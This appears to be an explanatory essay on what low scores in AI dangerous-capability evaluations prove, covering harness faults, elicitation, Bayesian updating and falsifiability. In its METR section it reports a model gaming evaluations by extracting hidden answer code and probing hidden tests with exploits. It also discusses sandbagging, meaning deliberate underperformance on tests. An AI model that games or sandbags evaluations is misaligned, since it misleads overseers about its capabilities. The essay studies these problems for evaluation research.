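# What a low score proves: knowledge tests, agentic tests and the claim that an AI model lacks a capability

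## What a low score can and cannot show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers run these evaluations on their own models before release. Government bodies also run them, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which started work in 2023 and often gets access to a model before the public does. Companies and governments use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs.

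*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats a model's success on a task as conclusive evidence that it can do at least that much. A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the capability, meaning that no reasonable way of prompting, equipping or further training it would enable it to do the task. Or it may have the capability, and the test failed to bring it out. The score looks the same either way, so its value as evidence depends on how often the test misses models that can do the task.

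### Knowledge tests and agentic tests

A knowledge test is a set of questions that a model answers from what it has learned, usually in one reply and without tools. *CyberMetric* (2024) introduced one for computer security. Each question has four options, and according to *RedSage* (2026), the material comes from official standards, books and research papers. An invented example of this type of question is "Which of 128, 160, 192 and 256 bits is not a key length that the AES encryption standard allows?" The correct answer is 160. A program checks the model's choices against an answer key, and the score is the share that are correct. Experienced professionals who took an 80-question version from memory scored as high as 88.75%.

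*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) applied the same format to weapons of mass destruction, with 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions leave out sensitive material and cover the precursors and components of hazardous information, and topics close to it. Developers still use the benchmark. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a new coding model, gives that model's score on the biology questions as 78.1%, against 83.2% to 86.4% for three other openly available models. Random guessing would score about 25%. A "low" score on a knowledge test is therefore often low only relative to other models, and a model that scores 78.1% knows, or can guess, most of the answers.

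An agentic test gives the model a goal and tools, lets it work through many steps, and scores the result. *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* defines these tests by their complex tasks, which require interaction with an environment. One example is AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

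Both kinds of test run inside a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory, runs the task and scores it. For multiple-choice questions, the harness can be a short script that sends the question and reads off a letter. For a long task, it has to keep the environment running, pass along the model's commands, and handle a record of earlier work that grows too long for the model to take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model had to replace earlier turns with its own summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. A bad summary can cause a run to fail even if it was going well.

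The two formats also differ in how closely they resemble the harm that worries evaluators. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a score on WMDP's chemistry questions does not establish that a model can use the knowledge in a multistep task. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) has a similar caution about the biology questions, since real capability may require tool use. Inferring safety from a low knowledge score takes two steps, from the score to missing knowledge and from missing knowledge to an inability to act. The second step is weak if the model could look up what it doesn't know. An agentic test resembles the harmful act much more closely, but it also gives the model many more ways to fail for reasons unrelated to skill.

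### Three claims that a low score might support

Evaluators and their readers use low scores to back at least three different claims:

1. The model did not do the task in this setup.
2. The model cannot do the task with reasonable elicitation. (Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out a model's best performance.)
3. The model could not do the task after later improvement, such as more training or better tools.

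AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that represents an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical plant. In April 2026 the model did not complete it. AISI added that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was therefore a poor guide to what Mythos Preview would be able to do even weeks later. It is still unknown whether the April version could have completed the test with better prompts or tools, since the newer checkpoint's success does not settle that.

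Even the modest claim that a model did not do the task in this setup can be true and still mislead, because a broken harness can produce a low score that has nothing to do with the model. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one of them, SecEval, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The test allowed five tokens per answer, but the online service hosting the model rejected any limit below 16, so every request returned an error. The model scored above zero only because letters in some error messages happened to match the answer key. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

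Evaluators sometimes hold scores down on purpose. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its measure. Results under the cap are good for comparing models but poor evidence of the most any of them can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is careful to describe only performance when it reports that Moonshot AI's model performed "significantly below" recent frontier models on The Last Ones.

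Evaluators can't say that a model lacks a capability unless they have tried to elicit it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. How much effort is reasonable depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart argue, evaluators need to be better than the attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, which is plausible against amateurs but much less so against a well-funded state. They set a higher standard for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities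 that no evaluator had found. They conclude that a failed attempt to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

A low score also may not show which ability the model lacked. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and modify, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI wrote that the runs alone could not show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to someone deciding what to do about the model, because a human attacker could supply the planning.

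Claims about later improvement are forecasts, and a test of today's model is only indirect evidence for them. The usual approach is to look for weaker precursor abilities and assume that dangerous ones will arrive later. Barnett and Thiergart object that dangerous abilities might appear at the same time as their precursors, or without them. Recent results also give some reason for caution. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it, but the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Sol's score was a fair measure of Sol but did not predict how its successors would do. AISI called even the newer models' results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'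 UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### How far a low score should move an estimate

There is a standard rule for changing an estimate in the light of a test result, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of AI models. It works on odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

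The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it. For a low score, the numerator is the miss rate, which is the probability that a model with the capability still scores low. If a model without the capability always scores low, the denominator is 1 and the likelihood ratio equals the miss rate.

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that a model has a 30% chance of having some capability, which is odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The model then scores low on a test that misses 5% of capable models. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.05 gives odds of about 0.021, or a probability of 2.1%. If the test misses half of all capable models, the odds are about 0.21 and the probability is 17.6%.

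Counting heads gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 have the capability and 700 do not. The better test gives a low score to 15 of the 300 and to all 700 of the others, so 15 of the 715 low scorers are capable. The worse test gives a low score to 150 of the 300, which makes 150 out of 850. The same calculation for other starting points:

| Probability before the test | After a low score, if the test misses 5% | If it misses 50% | If it misses 90% |
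| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 53.8% | 67.7% |

A test that misses 90% of capable models barely changes the estimate, whatever the starting point. Whether 2.1% is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds after the test must be no higher than 1 to 100. Starting from 30%, that requires a test with a miss rate of about 2.3% or less, so even the better test in the example misses too many capable models.

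The strength of the evidence from a low score also depends on how often models without the capability score low, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Take two tests that each miss 10% of capable models, and a model with a 30% prior probability of having the capability. If models without the capability score low 90% of the time on the first test and 15% of the time on the second, a low score reduces that probability to 4.5% on the first and 22.2% on the second. Multiple-choice tests are more exposed to this problem than agentic tests, because a model can guess the right option without the knowledge but can't complete a 32-step network takeover by guessing. *Deep Ignorance* dropped every WMDP biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273.

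The miss rate is the number evaluators most need and seldom have. The direct way to estimate it is to run the test on a model known to have the capability and count the failures. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none report the resulting rate, and that a low score cannot be weighed at all without it. The miss rate also varies between models. The newest OpenAI models' clean record on Zero Energy shows that models can pass the test, but a model that is only just good enough would presumably fail it much more often. The rate also depends on the claim. A model that would gain the capability with another few months of training will nearly always score low today, so a low score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim about later improvement and is almost worthless as evidence. Repeating a test reduces only the misses caused by bad luck,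 not those caused by a fault that affects every attempt.

The percentages in these examples are illustrative, and the dispute is over the real miss rates, not the arithmetic. Some argue that agentic tests miss capable models so often that a low score needs a wide safety margin to allow for what further elicitation might reach, while a low score on a knowledge test can be taken closer to face value. Critics reply that with a wide enough margin, no low score could count against the capability, which makes the test unfalsifiable. Others reject the division by format. They point out that SecEval was a knowledge test, and argue that what matters is whether the evaluators checked that a capable model could have succeeded in the setup they used.

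## The case for wide margins on agentic tests

People who want wide margins first point to the length of agentic tasks. An exam question takes one reply, and a wrong answer doesn't affect the other questions. On a long task, a model can be good at nearly everything the task requires and still fail most of the time. A modest improvement in the model or its tools can then turn most of those failures into successes.

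### How small weaknesses multiply

If a task has 40 steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent probability p of getting each step right, it finishes the task with probability p^40. Raising p from 95% to 99% raises that probability from 12.9% to 66.9%. On a test of single questions, the same improvement raises the score by only 4 points.

| Reliability per step | Single question | Task of 10 steps | Task of 40 steps |
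| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 85% | 19.7% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 34.9% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 59.9% | 12.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 90.4% | 66.9% |

A model that gets 85% of steps right finishes the 40-step task about once in 665 attempts, and a model that gets half of them right practically never finishes. Ten attempts will almost certainly produce a score of zero for both, although the first model is far closer to success. A test made up of single questions would quickly show the difference between them.

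Even a 12.9% success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can easily retry. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, while an evaluator who runs ten has about a 25% chance of seeing no success.

This calculation is too pessimistic about agents that can notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that mistypes a command, for example, usually gets an error message and can try again. If it repairs a share r of its slips, its effective reliability per step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × r. With p at 95% and r at 80%, that is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and the chance of finishing rises from 12.9% to 66.9%. This weakens the case for margins in one respect. If an agent repairs most of its slips and still scores near zero, slips are probably not the reason, and the evaluator should look for a step the model can't do at all or a fault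 that comes back on every attempt.

Recovery also depends on the harness, because an agent can repair only the mistakes it can see. If the harness cuts off long error messages, or a summary of earlier work leaves out what the agent has already tried, r can fall from 80% to zero, and the score drops from 66.9% to 12.9% with no change in the model. To limit this problem, METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, tries to design tasks that isolate the abilities to reason, explore and recover from errors, and to avoid tasks on which the score depends heavily on tooling.

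Independent slips are also only part of why real agents fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, around the length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, eight attempts per task (METR's usual number at the time) would have given the same result all eight times on fewer than 1% of tasks. This must be partly because tasks that take humans equally long are not equally hard for a model. But many failures evidently recur whenever the model attempts the same task, and slightly better reliability at every step might not fix them. A recurring failure could come from a real gap in skill or a fault in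 the setup for that task.

METR's statistical work does not settle how well the chain of steps describes agents. METR (2026) compared its standard way of fitting a curve to a model's results with several others, including a Weibull survival curve. Statisticians use this curve for lifetimes, and here a failed task takes the place of a death. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout the task, the Weibull curve is the continuous version of the 40-step calculation. It predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit about as well as METR's standard curve did.

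### Faults that have nothing to do with skill

An agent needs working tools, enough memory, a large enough token budget and a harness that keeps it going until it finishes. A fault in any of these can ruin an attempt that was going well. A tool might return garbled output, a password the agent found early might drop out of its memory, or the model might stop and report success with the work half done.

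A bug that always ruins one question in a 40-question quiz lowers the score by at most 2.5 points, but a bug that always ruins one step of a 40-step task lowers the score to zero unless the agent finds a way round it. A capable model therefore has many more ways to get a low agentic score than to get a single question wrong. A bug that affects every question, like the token limit in SecEval, can ruin a quiz score too, but an evaluator can usually find it by reading a handful of replies. Finding out why an agent failed at step 27 may take hours of reading logs.

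METR's procedure illustrates how much can go wrong. Its staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run about 1,000 attempts on a larger test set. This should in theory take about a day, but METR allows at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to check whether the model cheated or had too few tokens.

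Evaluators can put less effort into eliciting the abilities of weaker models. When METR tested a group of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025, it spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. METR warned that other harnesses might elicit much better performance. Most of the models had a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt, while two versions of DeepSeek-R1 had 8 million. METR expected that only Qwen2.5-72B would gain substantially from a larger budget, but it had trouble running that model with one because its hosting service was unreliable. Evaluators have little reason to spend weeks on a model that looks weak, so low scores may be the least complete, which is a practical reason to give them wide margins.

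Some researchers avoid such faults with a different style of test, in which a person may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes this approach. For example, the researcher Nicholas Carlini used agents running Anthropic's Claude to build a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, which took weeks of agent time and a great deal of supporting software. Such tests use very small samples and rely on people reading the logs, so they are better for finding an ability than for estimating how often a model lacks it.

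Help of this kind can also make a model look more capable than it is. According to METR's guidance on elicitation, evaluators may underestimate a model if they miss a limitation that a developer could easily fix, and overestimate it if they dismiss a real failure as spurious. METR also notes that its own estimate of how much elicitation helps may be too high, because the tasks it chose may have suited the best agents of the time too closely. So even with a wide margin, evaluators need to judge whether individual failures are real.

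### METR's test of o1-preview

METR faced this problem in 2024 with o1-preview, an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering. In late August and early September, METR tested it and a smaller model, o1-mini, on multi-step tasks. Their scores did not exceed those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. METR still reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", rather than concluding that the new models added no risk.

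The harness, meaning the software around the models, was a large part of the reason. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), the models handled tools badly and responded poorly to feedback in a basic harness, but they wrote good code in a single step, made coherent plans and gave useful suggestions. METR then changed only the harness, using one better suited to the models in which they advised other agents, and their performance matched that of the best public model.

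The pattern of strengths and weaknesses mattered as much as the gain. A model that plans well but mishandles its tools is probably closer to success than one that can't form a plan at all, because developers know how to improve tool use with a better harness or more training. *METR Time Horizons*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, records that METR slightly modified its standard harness for o1 and o1-preview in later measurements.

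US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes that tested o1 before release, were also cautious, describing their findings as preliminary and as a partial assessment at one point in time.

The o1-preview case is good evidence that a middling agentic score can understate a model's ability, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap. The better harness only brought the models level with an existing model, and METR was cautious about what it might have missed.

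### How wide the ranges were in 2026

METR's more recent measurements come with ranges, which give some idea of how precisely a good agentic test can place a model. METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, t, and then fits a curve for the model's probability of success:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A 50% time horizon of 12 hours means that the model is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours.

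For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

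Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements in that range unreliable. In January, METR (2026) had already tried to address the shortage of long tasks by raising the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to place, because it cheated. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

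| How METR treats attempts in which Sol cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time human work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so little data remained to limit how high the estimate could go. METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement.

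Cheating can also give a capable model a low score. An attempt in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the work honestly, so evaluators who count it as a failure may underestimate the model. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this mostly on evidence from outside the time-horizon test, namely other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

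These ranges are for strong models, none of which scored low. They are wide mainly because the tests had few tasks that were hard enough for those models, whereas for a low-scoring model there are too few easy ones. In METR's March analysis, choices of method generally affected the results of less capable models less. So the ranges don't show how often a model at the bottom of a test has a hidden ability, but they do show that a careful evaluator with hundreds of tasks and repeated attempts may be unable to estimate an agent's ability to within a factor of ten.

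Errors in these tests can also make an estimate too high. METR's March analysis found that the choice of tasks alone often left an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction, but most reasonable changes to the statistical method lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models. Leaving out tasks that had been made public cut Opus 4.6's estimate by 40%, to a little over 7 hours, although that probably reflects a few tasks on which it did very well. In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its performance, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Statistical noise of this kind is a reason for caution about any single estimate, but the case for adding an upward margin has to rest on incomplete elicitation.

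METR's later work moved towards other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days and called the evaluation preliminary. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

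That score really is low, and some of the arguments for a margin don't apply well to it. The models presumably submitted complete designs, which METR's staff judged to be poor, so broken tools are a less likely explanation than they would be for an agent that never finished. The models might still have done better with examples of good evaluations or several rounds of feedback.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

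Barnett and Thiergart's argument would justify a margin on any test, not only on agentic ones. They hold that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds, because an evaluator has no principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have worked. The model might succeed with further training, a better harness or a new way of interacting with it. They add that a model can learn from what it reads during a task (in-context learning). A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might therefore pick up what it lacks along the way.

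*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already noted that testing is limited because models sometimes have capabilities researchers do not know about. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that more thorough evaluation can't solve this problem as long as evaluators can observe only a model's behaviour.

A good score does not always set a lower bound on capability. Because models can guess on multiple-choice tests, only a score well above chance sets a lower bound on knowledge. A model can also pass an agentic test by cheating, as Sol did. Extracting the answer from hidden source code shows some skill at finding weaknesses, but it does not show that the model can do the task.

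It is also unclear whether a model that succeeds in a test can do at least as well outside it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that ability in one setting may not carry over to another, and they worry that models could do much better in real use than in tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives evidence of the opposite gap. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 4 hours at an 80% success rate. On real work inside AI companies, Naam puts the equivalent figure at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. The company figures come from everyday research work, not attempts to cause harm, and researchers may not try as hard as an attacker would to get the most out of a model. But they are a good reason not to assume that test scores always understate performance outside the test.

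The upper-bound half of the claim also applies in principle to knowledge tests, since no evaluator can prove that a better prompt would not have produced the right answer. In practice, the reasons for it are much weaker for knowledge tests. In Barnett and Thiergart's main example, a security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws at first, and 71% on a single attempt with a new harness. A question answered in one reply has hardly any harness to improve, and it gives the model little to learn from beyond the question and the options. Better prompting can help a model reason from facts it has, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Further training could supply it, but then the model would have gained the knowledge after the test.

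The two remaining causes of a misleadingly low knowledge score are refusal to answer and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Both can also affect agentic tests. Barnett and Thiergart think that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, might overcome sandbagging where people can provide the training data, but not for abilities beyond human knowledge. A knowledge test suits this remedy well because its answer key provides such data. An evaluator can train the model on some of the questions and see whether its score rises on the rest.

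A careful evaluator can put a fairly tight upper bound on what a model knows, though that bound leaves out anything the model could look up. An agentic test gives a looser upper bound on what the model can do.

Because Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations are reliable, they advise developers to commit to halting development at much more conservative thresholds than reliable evaluations would require. They admit that nobody knows exactly how conservative is enough. Taken strictly, their argument would rule out any answer, because a margin of any fixed size is a claim about how much ability a test could have missed. People who favour wide margins need a weaker version, in which evaluators can estimate upper bounds on ability, but less precisely for agentic tasks than for knowledge. That difference may not last. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that agentic abilities may become easier to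 elicit as developers train models directly for such work and the models depend less on special tools, though they call this prediction very uncertain.

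## The objection that wide margins make the tests unfalsifiable

Suppose an agent fails a simulated network attack ten times out of ten, and the evaluator blames the harness. She builds a better one and the agent fails again, so she blames the token budget, then the prompts, then the lack of fine-tuning. If evaluators may explain away every low agentic score like this while treating a high score as proof of danger, the test can confirm their fears but can never show that a model lacks a capability.

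If wide margins made the tests unfalsifiable, a developer would have little reason to pay for them, because a low score could never earn its model lighter safeguards. Two people who disagreed about how wide a margin should be could not settle it by running a test. The same reasoning would also apply to models that nobody worries about. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could do little more than continue a passage of text, but no test can rule out that an ingenious harness would let it take over a corporate network.

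Kaur quantifies the imbalance for red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful output from a model. The hypothesis is that some elicitation procedure could make the model produce a certain harmful output. If evaluators get that output and can reproduce it, the likelihood ratio is 1/ε, where ε is the procedure's false-positive rate, so an ε of 5% multiplies the odds by 20. If they don't get it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however many prompts they tried, because a model that would produce the output only under a very unusual procedure is almost indistinguishable from one that never would.

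### The same problem in the philosophy of science

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. Whether an observation could contradict a statement depends partly on the statement's form. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no search can refute "there is a white raven somewhere", because the bird might be in a place no one has searched. Popper called claims of the second kind strictly existential statements and counted them as unfalsifiable.

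The claim that some way of prompting, equipping or training this model would make it carry out the attack has the same form as the claim that a white raven exists. The claim that no such way exists has the form of "all ravens are black", and a single success refutes it. This difference accounts for much of the asymmetry that Barnett and Thiergart describe, in which tests set lower bounds on ability but not upper ones.

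An existential claim becomes refutable once it limits where to look, as in "There is a white raven in this aviary." Evaluators can limit their claims by naming the harnesses, budgets and kinds of training that count, though the claims then cover less. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration. The claim that a model can't do a task "with reasonable elicitation" is refutable to the extent that people agree on what is reasonable.

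Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, applies Popper's principle to claims of AI success. He argues that recent reports of language models deriving new science fail the principle because outsiders can't search the training data for an existing answer, companies keep updating the models, and researchers rarely publish their failed attempts or full transcripts. His complaint partly resembles the objection to wide margins, because in both cases readers can't see what the researchers tried. An evaluator who published the transcripts of every failed attempt, with the harness used for each, would at least give critics something specific to dispute.

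The evaluator who keeps blaming the setup is exploiting a problem that the physicist Pierre Duhem described in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. When a prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The prediction that a capable model will pass an agentic test assumes that the tools work, that the memory and token budget are sufficient, and that the model is trying. After a low score, an evaluator can always keep believing that the model is capable and reject one of these assumptions instead.

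*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out these assumptions for an argument that a model is unable to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. One claim covers ordinary weak elicitation, another covers sandbagging, and a third is that these are all the key sources of under-elicitation. The third claim allows an endless margin, since a doubter can always imagine a source that nobody listed. The template calls for evidence that others can examine, such as a documented elicitation process and an independent review of the transcripts. *Declare and Justify* (2024) similarly says that developers should state and justify the key assumptions behind their evaluations. Neither step can prove that the list is complete, but a doubter would then have to name the missing item.

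Some excuses for failure are correct. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the ability. It cites a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Here a researcher blamed the setup, changed it, and got the improvement that the explanation predicted.

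They also discuss a dispute in which the excuse for a low score is unresolved. Language models did well on letter puzzles, such as working out how one string of letters changes into another, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Their reply can be refuted, because it implies that a model with an interpreter should recover most of the lost performance.

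Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. This rules out some excuses for failure on agentic tests. An evaluator can excuse a failure caused by garbled tool output, which has nothing to do with hacking skill. But if the claim is that the model could run an attack alone, keeping track of the plan is part of that ability, so an evaluator can't blame the setup when the model loses track at step 27.

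Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, described a series of such excuses in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. An imaginary astronomer finds that a planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts, and suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When a larger telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet. When a satellite finds no dust, he blames a magnetic field for disturbing its instruments. Lakatos thought it could be reasonable to protect a theory in this way if each change predicted something new and some of those predictions came true. If the changes only explained away each failure after it happened, he called the research programme degenerating.

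The history of astronomy has examples of both. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found that planet, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the oddity in 1915. METR's experience with o1-preview, which scored higher in a better harness, resembles the discovery of Neptune on a small scale. An evaluator who replaces the harness five times without any improvement, and then blames a sixth feature, is more like the astronomers who searched for the second planet. Lakatos set no deadline for giving up, though, so his standard is better for judging a record of excuses than a single low score.

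### Why a test that can confirm can also disconfirm

The idea that a test can only confirm conflicts with a basic rule of probability. An evaluator's estimate before a test must equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is:

estimate before = P(high score) × estimate after a high score + P(low score) × estimate after a low score

In the earlier example, the prior probability that the model has the capability is 30%, and the test misses half of capable models. If no model without the capability can pass, the model has a 15% chance of scoring high, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and an 85% chance of scoring low, which would lower it to 17.6%. The weighted average is 0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 17.6%, which is 30%.

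Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a capability and a 15% chance that it will score high on a test for it. If she would go to 100% after a high score but stay at 30% after a low one, her average estimate after the test would be 40.5%. She could predict that rise of 10.5 points before running the test, so she should already have raised her estimate. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a high score must therefore lower it after a low one, unless they are certain that a high score won't happen.

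High and low scores can change an evaluator's estimate by very different amounts. In the example, a high score adds 70 points and a low score takes away only 12.4. These balance because low scores are much more common. If the test missed 90% of capable models, a high score would still add 70 points but would occur only 3% of the time, and a low score would take away just 2.2. So an evaluator can react strongly to success and hardly at all to failure without being inconsistent, provided that she didn't expect success.

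Cheating reduces how far either score moves the estimate. Suppose 10% of models without the capability also score high by exploiting the test. A high score then occurs 22% of the time and raises the estimate to only 68.2%, while a low score lowers it to 19.2% instead of 17.6%. The average estimate, weighted by how often each score occurs, is still 30%.

The rule also applies to an evaluator who suspects sandbagging. If a high score would raise her estimate that a model has a dangerous ability, a low score must lower that estimate, even if she thinks the model may be hiding the ability. The low score can still raise her estimate that the model is hiding the ability. Suppose that 70 of 100 models lack the ability and score low. Of the 30 that have it, ten hide it and always score low, five score low because of faults in the setup, and the rest score high. Among the 85 low scorers, 11.8% are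 hiding the ability, up from 10% of all the models, and 17.6% have it, down from 30%.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has applied the same reasoning to the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence". He argues that if finding a fossil intermediate between two species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence against it. That evidence may be extremely weak, because few animals become fossils and people have dug in few places. He also discusses Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose net can't hold small fish, and who therefore learns nothing about small fish from not catching any. Similarly, SecEval's five-token limit made a high score impossible, so a low score was no evidence about a model's knowledge.

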